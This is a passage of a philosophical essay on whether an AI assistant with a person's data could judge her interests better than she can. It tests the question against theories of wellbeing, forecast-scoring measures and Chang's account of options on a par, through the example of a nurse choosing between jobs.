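# Could an AI know a person's interests better than the person does?

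## What the claim says

Some writers now argue that an AI system with a detailed record of one person's messages, purchases and sleep, and with patterns drawn from millions of other people, could judge that person's interests more accurately than the person can. "Interests" here means what is good for a person, whether or not the person wants it or would choose it. The claim conflicts with the presumption in most societies that an adult is the best judge of his or her own interests. Because of that presumption, doctors ask patients for consent, employers let staff pick their own pension funds, and economists tend to read a purchase as evidence that the buyer is better off for it. The presumption has never covered young children or people in a coma, and parents and spouses have long claimed to know better in particular cases.

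The best-known defence of the presumption that people are the best judges of their own interests is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues first that nobody else cares as much about a person's wellbeing as that person does. He then argues that even an ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" those of anybody else about "his own feelings and circumstances".

Mill claims only that people have better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does. They may not use those means, and the claim gives an ordinary person no special insight into what a drug or a mortgage will do. Mill accepts that people make mistakes about their own affairs, but he thinks those mistakes do less harm than letting others constrain them. He objects that outsiders rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong and, even when right, are likely to be misapplied to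 individual cases because outsiders see those cases only from without. Personal data bears on this last point, since an outsider who has read two years of someone's messages has a somewhat closer view of that person's case.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the book *Nudge*, builds on that opening in *Liberal AI* (2026). He reads Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defending freedom of choice on the ground that individuals know things outsiders don't. Hayek argued that central planners lack the knowledge scattered among individuals. Sunstein argues that AI-powered "Choice Engines", which take in some facts about a person and return a recommendation, can help people overcome missing information and behavioural biases while leaving them free to choose. In a 2024 draft of an earlier paper, *Brave New World?*, he gives the example of a fuel-efficient car that costs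 $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer with present bias, the habit of giving today's costs too much weight, may turn it down. An AI system need not share the bias, though Sunstein grants that it might, and could mark the car "Best For You".

In the same draft, Sunstein answers Mill's worry about general presumptions. He reports that calorie labels seem to change the behaviour of people without self-control problems more than that of the people they are meant to help. A uniform measure can therefore have more effect on the wrong people, and he suggests personalised advice as the remedy.

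How far this goes is disputed. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay against *Liberal AI*, summarises its logic as saying that freedom of choice rests on the chooser knowing best, and that AI "disrupts that claim by knowing better", even about what she will want next year. That is the critic's wording. Sunstein's abstract speaks of help with information and bias, a much weaker claim, because a system that tells a buyer what she will spend on petrol knows something about cars and perhaps nothing about her. He also suggests a limit in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, which says that algorithms may lack "local knowledge", the private information that people hold. It gives romantic attraction as an example and leaves open how much more data would help. The strong version still deserves a test, since it would remove the chooser's advantage on which Mill relied. Even if it were true, knowing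 better would not by itself entitle anyone to overrule the person, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed for human flourishing, leaves unresolved who would have the standing to do so.

### A sentence with five blanks

The strong claim is that a system S knows a person P's interests in a domain D at a time T better than P does, by some standard K.

The form adapts a definition from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority for you if that person is much better placed than you are to find the truth on some subject. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, defines the notion relative to a particular recipient, a domain, a time and a cognitive good such as knowledge or understanding. A virologist has authority over a layperson on viruses but not on plumbing. A doctor whose advice was sound last year loses her authority on the day she makes an obvious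 error, such as prescribing 4,000 pills. For a claim about interests, the cognitive good is replaced by K, the standard of good, which is the theory of wellbeing that fixes what a person's interests are.

A nurse is deciding whether to leave shift work for an office job, and her AI assistant has two years of her messages, calendar and sleep records. One specific version of the claim is that, today, the assistant knows her interests regarding sleep better than she does, where her interests consist in a good average mood over the coming year. This version is either true or false, and someone could try to find out which.

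Changing any one blank can change whether the claim holds. Without her records (a different S), the same model can draw only on what is true of nurses in general. A colleague who keeps a careful sleep diary (a different P) may already know whatever the assistant could tell her. If D is friendship instead of sleep, the records contain less, because much of what ties the nurse to her ward happens at the bedside and leaves no messages. If T is six months after the switch, she has lived through what she could only imagine before. Jäger remarks that nobody is an authority over herself at a single moment, but that a person may be an authority over her self at other times, and the nurse next spring may well be an authority over herself today. Finally, if K is what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned without error, an extra hour of sleep may count for less than a place on a ward that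 she trained for years to join.

If any blank is left open, the sentence is like "x is greater than 5", which is neither true nor false until x has a value. People say, without further detail, that AI knows us better than we know ourselves. One could make that remark true or false by generalising over the blanks. If it covers every domain, a single counterexample refutes it. If it covers at least one, it is probably true but hardly worth saying, since a watch that records minutes asleep is likely to be more accurate than its wearer's memory of the night.

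The words "better" and "knows" also need defining. "Better" requires a margin. Jäger observes that if one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. He adds that the size of the gap needed depends on circumstances, including the stakes. "Knows" is difficult because some accounts of authority require beliefs and an ability to give reasons, and it is doubtful that software has either. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, favours accounts that require only reliability and a superior position. On that reading, the assistant knows better if its judgements about the nurse prove more accurate than her own.

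An AI that is accurate on average can still be wrong in a case where the nurse is right. Lange argues that a reliable system's output should add to a person's own reasons, not replace them. He argues that she should not defer when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, or when she has evidence that it plausibly did not consider. For example, the nurse may have heard in a corridor that her ward is about to close, which her calendar would not show.

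An AI can also seem better placed to know a person's interests than it is. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on AI systems that model an individual's mind, warns that people may trust a product presented as "a model of your mind" over the person's own report. In one of its cases, a therapist may come to read a patient's disagreement with the model as a symptom that the model predicted. The therapist would then be treating the best evidence against the model as evidence for it.

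### Five things a system might know

An AI might know at least five kinds of things about a person, and people who argue about the claim often mean different ones. In the table, a trait is a lasting disposition, and a preference is a ranking of one option over another.

| What the system might know | In the nurse's case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A trait | She sleeps badly after any change of routine | Repeated measurement over many months |
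| A preference | She ranks regular hours above higher pay | Her stated ranking, or past choices between the two |
| A coming choice | She will hand in her notice before the summer | Whether she does |
| A coming experience | How rested and how lonely she will feel six months into the office job | Her own ratings at that point |
| What is good for her | Her life will go better if she leaves the ward | No single observation; it depends on the standard of good |

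Success in one row does not guarantee success in the next. The assistant might correctly predict that the nurse will stay, based on three resignation letters she drafted and deleted, but staying might be bad for her. Sunstein argues, in discussing retirement plans, that a plan that serves employees' wellbeing need not be the one they would pick, because people may choose without appreciating the opportunities or the risks. What will feel better to a person may also not be better for her. The nurse might feel better in the office but be worse off there by a standard that treats achievement as good in itself.

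The claim concerns only the bottom row. The other four rows can supply evidence for it, and how much they supply depends on the standard. If a good life is a pleasant one, an accurate forecast of her feelings over the years would supply most of the evidence needed. If a good life means getting what she would want if she were fully informed, the forecast matters only to the extent that she cares about how she feels.

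Correct forecasts of each effect of a choice do not determine how much each effect should count in a person's life as a whole. Suppose the assistant correctly forecasts, on a common scale, that the move will improve her sleep by 3 points, reduce her companionship by 4 and worsen her finances by 1. With equal weights, the total is 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, and she should stay. If sleep counts double, the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = +1, and she should go.

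Cosmos Institute presses this point against Sunstein. A Choice Engine steers people towards what they would choose with adequate information and without bias, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. If the nurse cares more about the next three months than about the next ten years, that may be present bias, or it may be good sense if her mother is dying and the ward is across the road. According to the essay, the engine "necessarily" decides. That seems too strong, since a designer could take the weights from the nurse herself, and Sunstein insists that different people care about different things. But such an engine would rely on her judgement for the part of the question that its records do not answer.

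### Scoring a prediction

To compare the nurse with her assistant, an evaluator needs a measurement to treat as the truth, which researchers call the criterion. Suppose she takes the office job and, at the end of each of the first four months, rates how rested she feels from 0 to 10. Her ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 6 serve as the criterion. The minutes of sleep her watch records would be another, and a forecast could do well against one and badly against the other. Each is only a proxy for part of her good, and the case for choosing a criterion has to come from the standard of good.

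Before she started, the nurse predicted ratings of 6, 7, 8 and 9. The assistant predicted 5, 4, 4 and 5.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The nurse was 3 points too high every month, so her mean absolute error is 3. The assistant missed by 2, 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 1, so it is much more accurate on this measure.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when they rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The nurse's predictions climb by one point a month, as her ratings did, so her correlation is exactly 1. The assistant's predictions dip and recover while her ratings climb steadily, and its correlation is 0, so the nurse does better on this measure.

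Both results come from the same eight predictions, and which one matters depends on the use. If the nurse wants to know how tired she will be in the first month, the assistant's forecast is more useful. If she wants to know whether things will improve, her own forecast is more useful. Her optimism also won't distort her comparisons between jobs if she is equally optimistic about every job. Researchers more often compute correlations across people than across months, and there too a forecaster who is 3 points too high about everyone can have a correlation of 1. Correlations in the middle of the range also sound more impressive than they are. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of it unexplained.

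The last measure, test-retest agreement, is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. If the nurse answers 20 yes-or-no questions about her work in March and gives the same answer to 16 of them in April, her test-retest agreement is 80%. A model that matched 15 of her 20 April answers, or 75%, would be doing almost as well as her own March answers do, so the raw score of 75% would understate its performance.

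A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person's test-retest agreement would suggest. Suppose the nurse has a settled answer to every question, which she gives nine times in ten, and slips the rest of the time through haste or mood. Two rounds of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two settled answers, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two slips). A model that always returns the settled answer will match either round 90% of the time. It predicts her April answers better than her March answers do, though it may have learnt nothing about her that she could not have told it on a calmer day.

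## Choosing a standard for what is good for a person

An evaluator who scores forecasts against the nurse's ratings of how rested she feels assumes that feeling rested is part of her good, or at least a sign of it. Justifying that assumption requires a theory of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes two tasks for such a theory: listing the things that make a person's life go well, and explaining why they are good for her. Two philosophers may agree that evenings with friends are good for the nurse, one because she enjoys them and the other because she wants them. Their disagreement affects which evidence they need, because the first should look at her moods and the second at her wants.

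*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes and criticises the philosopher Derek Parfit's standard division of theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that what is best for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. Desire theorists hold that it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Many social scientists use another standard, on which a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied with it, and some philosophers combine the families.

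All of these are theories of what is good in itself. We don't need one to accept that a pharmacist knows better than most customers which tablet will stop a headache. The harder question is whether an outsider could also know better which ends a person's medicine, job or mortgage should serve.

### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is, and a person's good is the sum of these values. Suppose the nurse rates each hour of an eight-hour shift from −5 to +5. On the ward, she rates three hours with patients +4 and five hours of paperwork and alarms −1, for a total of 12 − 5 = 7. On a trial day in the office, she rates all eight hours +1, for a total of 8. By this measure, the office day was slightly better for her, though she may say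 the ward is the better job.

Nobody is better placed than the nurse to say how this hour feels. But she doesn't add up her hours by introspection, and she can't introspect on hours that haven't happened yet. An assistant with a thousand of her ratings could be right about the balance of good and bad hours even when she disagrees, and its evidence would be her own reports.

Mill was also a hedonist, but he thought that some kinds of pleasure are inherently more valuable than others, and he left the ranking to "competent judges" who have experienced both. If that rule extends to jobs, a former colleague who moved from a ward to an office can rank the satisfactions of the two, which the nurse cannot yet do. In *On Liberty*, Mill trusts the individual to know her own feelings best. The two positions are compatible, but under the rule about competent judges, the ranking depends on experience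 that the person choosing may lack.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she most valued for the rest of her life, without her knowing that they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in and don't think they would be giving up a better life. If they are right, an assistant could correctly predict everything the nurse will feel and still be wrong about what is good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism this quickly. People tend to get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they don't aim at pleasure, so a hedonist can explain why we value real activities for their own sake without conceding that they are good in themselves.

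### Getting what one wants

A person on the experience machine who wants to write a novel only seems to write one. Desire theorists count this as a loss because they hold that wellbeing consists in actually getting what one wants. Economists adopted the view because they can observe choices, while feelings are hard to measure and harder to compare between people. *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Heathwood, 2005) examines desire theories at length.

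Whether a desire is fulfilled depends on what the person wants and on what happens in the world. The nurse wants the patients she has discharged to stay well, and she can't tell whether they do by examining her own mind, but hospital readmission records provide evidence. On the plain version of the theory, her life goes better if they stay well even if she never finds out, so somebody with the records would know of the benefit before she did. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes a stricter version, which requires awareness and counts a benefit only at times when the person has the desire and it is fulfilled. If awareness is necessary, the person with the records loses this advantage, because the nurse doesn't benefit until she is aware that her patients are well.

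Desire theorists must also say which desires count. Parfit imagined a free and highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning. On an additive version of the theory, wellbeing is the number of fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, so taking up the drug would add 365 strong fulfilled desires a year and count as a gain, which few people would accept. A "global" version gives priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, so a person's wish not to become an addict outweighs the daily desires for the drug. Software that measured its success by the number of daily requests it satisfied would be applying the additive version, whatever its designers thought about wellbeing.

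Records of behaviour create a further problem, because people do things that don't appeal to them. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo uses Warren Quinn's case of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though he doesn't want music, doesn't enjoy flipping switches and sees nothing appealing in the result. He is "attracted" to radios roughly as electrons are attracted to protons, a comparison Fanciullo borrows from Heathwood. Turning on another radio does nothing for his wellbeing. Suppose the nurse opens the staff rota every night at eleven. The log is evidence that something moves her to do it, but she is much better placed than an AI reading the log to say whether she looks forward to her shifts or dreads them.

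The assistant might still be right even if she disagrees. People can have wants they are unaware of, and she may sincerely deny wanting to leave while every plan that excites her involves leaving. She may also be wrong about which of her present wants will last.

### From attitudes to self-knowledge

Hedonism and desire theories both make a person's good depend on her attitudes, meaning her feelings and wants. It is tempting to infer that she must therefore be the authority on it. Laid out in steps, the inference runs:

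1. What is good for the nurse depends on her attitudes.
2. She knows her attitudes better than anyone else does.
3. So she knows what is good for her better than anyone else does.

The word "attitudes" means different things in steps 1 and 2. Step 2 is plausible for the attitudes she has now and can report. The attitudes in step 1 include those she will have in ten years, and her good depends on how strong they are, what would change them and whether they are fulfilled. The argument is valid only if step 2 is that she knows *all* the facts on which her good depends better than anyone else does. That is a much stronger claim, and the readmission records are a counterexample to it.

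Facts about a person's attitudes are still facts, and other people can learn them. In *Gastronomic Realism*, the philosopher Don Loeb calls his dislike of green peppers "a perfectly ordinary psychological fact". A friend who knew this could predict that he won't finish a stew with green peppers in it. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) compares wants with sweetness. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of how he is built, what sugar is and the circumstances in which he eats it. A chemist who understood all this could say how a new compound would taste to a person who had never tried it. The person's own report settles how something tastes to him now, but he has no special insight into how the next thing will taste.

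People may also be unaware of what causes their attitudes. Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which Railton notes people often can't detect by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Although Lonnie knows better than anyone that he wants milk, a doctor knows better than he does why he feels so bad, what the milk will do to him and how he will feel about it in an hour.

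This removes one reason for thinking that outsiders can't know better, but it doesn't prove that they do. Settling that takes evidence about particular people and predictors. The nurse may turn out to be the better judge of most of her own attitudes, including future ones.

### When the person's verdict decides

Life satisfaction theories leave less room for an outsider to know better, because they rely on the person's own overall judgement of their life. L. W. Sumner defends a view of this kind in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Plant, 2025) argues that such theories are indistinguishable from the global desire theory, and that only these accounts let individuals decide what makes their lives go well. Under hedonism, the nurse does not decide what makes her life go well, because her moods count whether or not she thinks they matter.

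A judge who sentences someone to two years decides the sentence rather than discovering it, so a clerk who predicted it perfectly could not have corrected it. In the same way, the assistant might predict the nurse's verdict on her life but could not object that she gives companionship too much weight, because her weights are the standard.

If whatever the nurse now judges good is good for her because she judges it so, she cannot be wrong, and better information cannot improve her judgement. An analogy from the philosopher David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on Gwern's LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, shows why. A watch tracks the time, so it can be wrong, and it makes sense to keep the battery charged. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and charging the battery would be pointless.

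Under that theory, which sets no conditions, ordinary doubt would also make no sense. As Railton observes, people sometimes want a thing and wonder whether it is really part of their good, usually because they suspect that they know too little about it or about themselves. Sumner therefore requires the satisfaction to be informed and to be the person's own. Each condition concerns something an outsider could know. The nurse may be content only because nobody has told her that the ward is closing, or because she has learned from having poor options to ask for little.

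If what counts is satisfaction over a whole life, an outsider could also know better than the nurse. Most of the relevant verdicts don't exist yet, so she has to predict them as anyone else must. An assistant could predict that she will be satisfied in the office and be right by her own later verdict, though she flatly denies it today. But even perfect predictions may not settle which life is better for a person. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. Her verdicts then give no stable standard for comparing the two lives.

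So the inference from "a person's attitudes determine what is good for them" to "the person knows what is good for them" holds only for the judgment the person is making now, and only on a theory that sets no conditions on that judgment.

### The fully informed adviser

Informed-desire theorists try to tie a person's good to what she wants while allowing for her mistakes. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes the kind of experience that motivates this view. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Another man stops wanting to see someone hanged when he learns that the person is the defence attorney. In each case, what he wants afterwards seems better than what he wanted before, and the new information seems to be the reason. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) developed the idea at length.

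Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows that if we define a person's good as what he would want if informed, he may need more than the facts about one option. He may need to know the alternatives and understand the information. To know how a life would affect him, he may need to have lived it. He must also be good at choosing means to his ends. With all these changes, the informed person is hardly the same man. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learnt mathematics and loves proving hard theorems. That self's wish for a difficult problem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

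Railton's solution is to ask the informed self for advice instead of asking what it wants for itself. Let A be the person, and let A+ be the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no errors in reasoning from ends to means. Then:

*X is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's actual situation, would want A to want X.*

Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, how distasteful he would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, so he would want Lonnie to want them. Another traveller in the same state, Tad, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. We would ordinarily say that Tad knew what was good for him, at least if he knew the treatment and wasn't just lucky. The comparison also shows what would count as evidence for a claim about informed wants. Acting on wants that match their interests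 should, on the whole, leave people more satisfied than acting on wants that don't.

Railton thinks the claim is true because of facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because of what the imaginary adviser, Lonnie-Plus, wants. Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants because of those same facts. An outsider who knew enough of them could therefore reach the right answer without imagining a perfected Lonnie. Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, adds that we already speak of beliefs about a person's good as true or false, as when we say that a man has "gained a clearer idea" of it with experience.

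The theory also limits the objections an outsider can make. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she really is informed and isn't suffering from a neurosis, an informed-desire theorist has to accept that counting grass is best for her. A critic can point to a fact she has missed or an error in her reasoning, but can't object just because her aim is odd.

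Critics doubt that anyone could fully appreciate every life from a single viewpoint. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices that change the chooser, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life we choose, we come to value some of what it contains. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream flavour. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change one's tastes, but choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others over one of resolute obtuseness does, since it means cultivating or stifling certain sensibilities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

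Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. Gwern outlines the dilemma in Sobel's argument. If some knowledge of a life comes only from living it, the adviser has to live all the candidate lives. If she remembers each life as she lives the next, she knows too much to live the later ones as the person would. If she forgets each life before the next begins, she may contradict herself from one life to another, and somebody has to decide which judgement counts. Loeb adds that learning enough might take lifetimes, and that the adviser's judgement could change each time she learned more.

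Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, a standard that no judge of anything meets. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply to knowing *everything* about one's options, and would not apply to an account that required knowing only everything the person is capable of knowing. He also thinks she shows that the idea of an ideal adviser is vexing, but not that it is impossible. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation that Gwern summarises, denies that an adviser must adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it.

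The objections are strongest against comparisons between whole ways of life, and they barely apply to Lonnie's glass of milk. An adviser could tell the nurse whether regular nights would improve her health and her temper. It is less clear whether she would do better to spend the next twenty years at bedsides or in an office, because she would come to care about different things in each job. Railton allows that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing. An assistant that then called one of them best would be claiming more precision than the facts support.

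Rosati also doubts that the adviser's wants would matter to the person. In Norlin's retelling, only someone with empathy can grasp how much a tactless woman hurts her friends by pointing out their faults, so her adviser would need empathy that she lacks. Without it, she may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate may not care that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the pie. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motivations include her personal ideals, so a tactless woman who would like to be kinder already has a reason to listen.

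Shemmer worries about the adviser's motives. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that doesn't make cleaning good for the neighbour. Similarly, an adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. Theorists could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's wellbeing, which is the notion the theory sets out to define. Shemmer settles for the weaker requirement that someone the person has good reason to trust could in principle see the justification for the advice. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that the theory either struggles to explain why the adviser's wants should have any authority over the individual or is circular.

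Evaluators also can't simply give the nurse the facts and record what she then wants, because, as Railton warns, supplying information, or even asking people to reflect, can change the wants being measured. The theory itself is restricted too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because if the informed nurse would want the office job but the actual nurse doesn't, giving it to her now fulfils no desire she has. Anyone who thinks it would still benefit her holds an objective list theory and is using informed desires to find out what belongs on the list.

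### Goods on a list, and the need for engagement

John Finnis's list of basic goods includes knowledge, play and friendship. Martha Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and affiliation, and its items are capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, whether or not they choose to. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka hold that the items on such lists are good because they perfect human nature. Others appeal to basic needs, or hold only that each item makes a life better in its own way.

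Outsiders can often see whether a person has a good that is on the list. A blood test is better evidence of the nurse's health than her own impression, though a count of her messages is poor evidence of friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that we have only reflective judgement, helped by argument, to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts, and that the same is true of hedonism and desire theories. Two years of calendar entries are not evidence about whether knowledge is good in itself. A list theorist may also include autonomy, and then a choice the nurse makes for herself, even if less informed, has a value that an assistant's better choice lacks.

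On a bare list theory, an outsider can be right about what is good for a person even when the judgment conflicts with everything the person feels and wants. Many philosophers find that unacceptable. In "Facts and Values", another 1986 article, Railton called a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if it allows that this good might fail to engage him in any way. Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and religion may be good for most people, but it would be perverse to insist that they are good for Ann.

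Philosophers disagree about how to turn this thought into a rule. Dale Dorsey's version, which Fanciullo calls the Resonance Constraint, is that a thing is good for someone only if she values it in the right way. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong, because things can be good for infants and cats, which cannot value anything. He also thinks that a man who spent his days eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment would surely gain something, even if he did not value enjoyment. His own Engagement Constraint is that a thing is good for someone only if having it involves some positive feeling on her part, though she need not approve of the thing itself.

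The difference matters when an assistant disagrees with the nurse. Suppose she insists that friendship means nothing to her, yet she laughs with her colleagues every night and misses them on holiday. Under the Resonance Constraint, her opinion defeats the claim that those friendships are good for her, provided it is settled and not due to ignorance or irrationality. Under the Engagement Constraint, the assistant could be right that they are good for her. If she feels nothing for her colleagues, the assistant is wrong under either rule, even if friendship is good for people in general. So a list theorist who accepts the Engagement Constraint needs to know about this person's feelings as well as which things are good for humans. That constraint concerns what she feels when she has the good, so her indifference to a job today doesn't rule it out if she would come to enjoy it.

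Some philosophers reject such requirements. Sarch (2010) concludes that Rosati's five arguments fail to establish the related view that something can benefit a person only if she can care about it. If he is right, an outsider might be correct that a listed good benefits someone who will never care about it. Ann's case still makes that hard to accept.

On a common version of the hybrid theory, friendship or knowledge benefits a person only when she also enjoys it or wants it. Knowing what is good for her therefore means being right about both whether she has it and whether she enjoys or wants it. If the assistant is 90% sure that the ward gives the nurse real friendships and 70% sure that she enjoys them, and the two judgements are independent, it should be only 63% sure that the friendships benefit her. She is probably the better judge of whether she enjoys them, though an old friend may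 be a better judge of whether they are real.

### The nurse under each standard

| Standard | When the office job is better for her | Main evidence | Who is better placed | How the assistant could be right against her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | It brings more pleasure, less pain over the years | Her ratings, hour by hour | She is for the present; open for totals and the future | It adds up or forecasts her feelings more accurately |
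| Actual desire | It fulfils more of what she wants, with priority to wants about her whole life | Her statements, choices and signs of attraction, plus facts about the world | She is for most current wants; others may be for whether the world fulfils them | She overlooks a want, or misjudges what the job will deliver |
| Life satisfaction | She will judge her life better there | Her overall verdicts | She decides the current verdict; open for later ones | It foresees a verdict that she doesn't expect to give |
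| Informed desire | Her informed self would want her to want it | Effects of the job on someone like her; how her wants change with information | Whoever knows more of the relevant facts about her and the job | She lacks a fact or reasons badly |
| Objective list | It gives her more health, friendship, knowledge and so on | Observation of those goods, plus argument about the list | Outsiders for some goods; nobody has special data on the list itself | She undervalues a good that she would have, and be engaged by, in the office |
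| Hybrid | It gives her listed goods that she also enjoys or wants | Both kinds | Split between her and others | She misses either half |

The choice of standard doesn't always change the answer. If night shifts leave the nurse exhausted for years, she has less pleasure, gets less of what she wants and loses some of her health, so a claim that she should protect her sleep is fairly safe under any of these theories. It is harder to claim that she should give up the ward team, because the theories weigh companionship, achievement and comfort differently. An evaluator can therefore run the comparison under several standards and report where the results agree. Where they disagree, the evaluator has to defend one standard, and should do so before seeing the scores, because a system's high score under a standard isn't evidence that the standard is right. For example, a system trained on mood ratings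 is likely to score best if wellbeing is defined as mood.

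## Checking whether there is a fact to know

A standard for what is good for someone specifies what would make the office job better for the nurse than the ward job, but it doesn't guarantee that either job is better. If neither is better, an assistant that recommends the office job has not judged her interests more accurately than she has, however much it has read about her.

Villiger's *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) sorts choices by whether the person could, at least in principle, rank the options unaided. In an easy choice, she could do this by multiplying the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and adding up the results. One of Villiger's examples is a first taste of shellfish, which carries roughly a 3% risk of an allergic reaction. If she values a good meal at +5 and a reaction at −100, eating is worth 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 to her, more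 than the 0 she gets by declining. If her medical records put her own risk at 10%, the total falls to 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. An assistant that has read the records can then use her own values to recognize that she should decline, even if she mistakenly thinks she should eat.

Villiger assumes a rational user and an AI that draws the correct conclusion wherever the data exist. So better software would not remove the limits he finds in other kinds of choice.

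### Options on a par

*Hard Choices* (2017), by the philosopher Ruth Chang, starts with an example in which you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You then add enough whipped cream to the pie that it definitely tastes better than it did. You may find that the improved pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet, as it would if the two had tasted equally good.

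Those judgements rule out equality. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, say 7 out of 10 each, a pie improved to 8 would be tastier than the sorbet. It isn't, so the sorbet is neither better than the plain pie, nor worse, nor equal to it. Chang says the two are "on a par", meaning that there is a real difference between them but it doesn't favour either one. This tends to happen when two things are roughly as good as each other overall, but in very different ways.

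The same test works on jobs. If the nurse's two jobs were exactly equal for her, an extra $1,000 a year at the office would make the office job better. If she still can't call it better, the jobs may be on a par. Hedonists face the problem too. The nurse's totals of 7 for a day on the ward and 8 for a day in the office depend on measuring the pleasures of comforting a frightened patient and of a quiet hour at a desk on one scale. If those pleasures differ in kind, the one-point gap may be meaningless.

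She may just not know which job is better. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) answers this with the example of choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea by taste. If you have tasted both, you are the authority on which tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could have missed. Chang accepts that we don't have that authority over careers, and offers a more abstract argument for them. Suppose the office salary is cut until the office is clearly worse than the ward, then raised a little at a time until it is clearly better. The jobs are so different that no single dollar could plausibly turn the office from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. It is also implausible that the jobs are exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the office better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would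 have made the difference.

Chang admits that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which one grain never seems to matter, but she argues separately that vagueness doesn't explain such cases. Some other philosophers think "better" is a vague word, so that it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Boot accepts that none of the three usual relations holds, but rejects Chang's case for a fourth and sides with Joseph Raz, who holds that such options can't be compared at all. These disputes hardly matter for a claim about knowing better, because on all these views it is not true that the office is better. There is a ranking the assistant could have found only if the nurse is merely ignorant of it.

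Even if the jobs are on a par, there is something to know. If the nurse insists that the office job is better, an assistant that says they are on a par would know more than she does.

According to *Hard Choices*, a person in this position can commit or drift. People commit when they put themselves behind some feature of an option, such as being the person patients see at three in the morning, and so create a reason for choosing it. People drift when they choose without standing behind anything, like those who enter law to please their parents. Neither is irrational. The nurse's commitment may give her most reason to stay on the ward. An assistant might have predicted that she would commit, but it could not have discovered beforehand that the ward was better, because the ward was not better before she committed.

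If deciding to do something created a reason to do it, a gangster could give himself good reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps. Chang answers that a person can create reasons this way only when the reasons she already has are on a par. Her theory is about what people have reason to do, so applying it to interests requires the further claim that a person's life goes better for her when she pursues what she has committed to. A hedonist would accept that claim only if pursuing her commitments were also more pleasant.

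Villiger finds a modest use for AI in hard choices. Talking with a chatbot may help the nurse see what she wants to stand for, or she may find a reason in its text and make it her own. If she simply takes whichever job it names, she has not committed to anything and might as well have tossed a coin. Villiger also describes a difficulty for systems that learn from behaviour, which is that commitment can produce the same choices as an existing preference, and drifting the same choices as indifference. Someone who commits to tennis when it is on a par with football will play tennis again next week, just as she would if she had always preferred it. Someone who drifts into tennis may play football next week, just as she might if she were indifferent.

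### Choices that change the chooser

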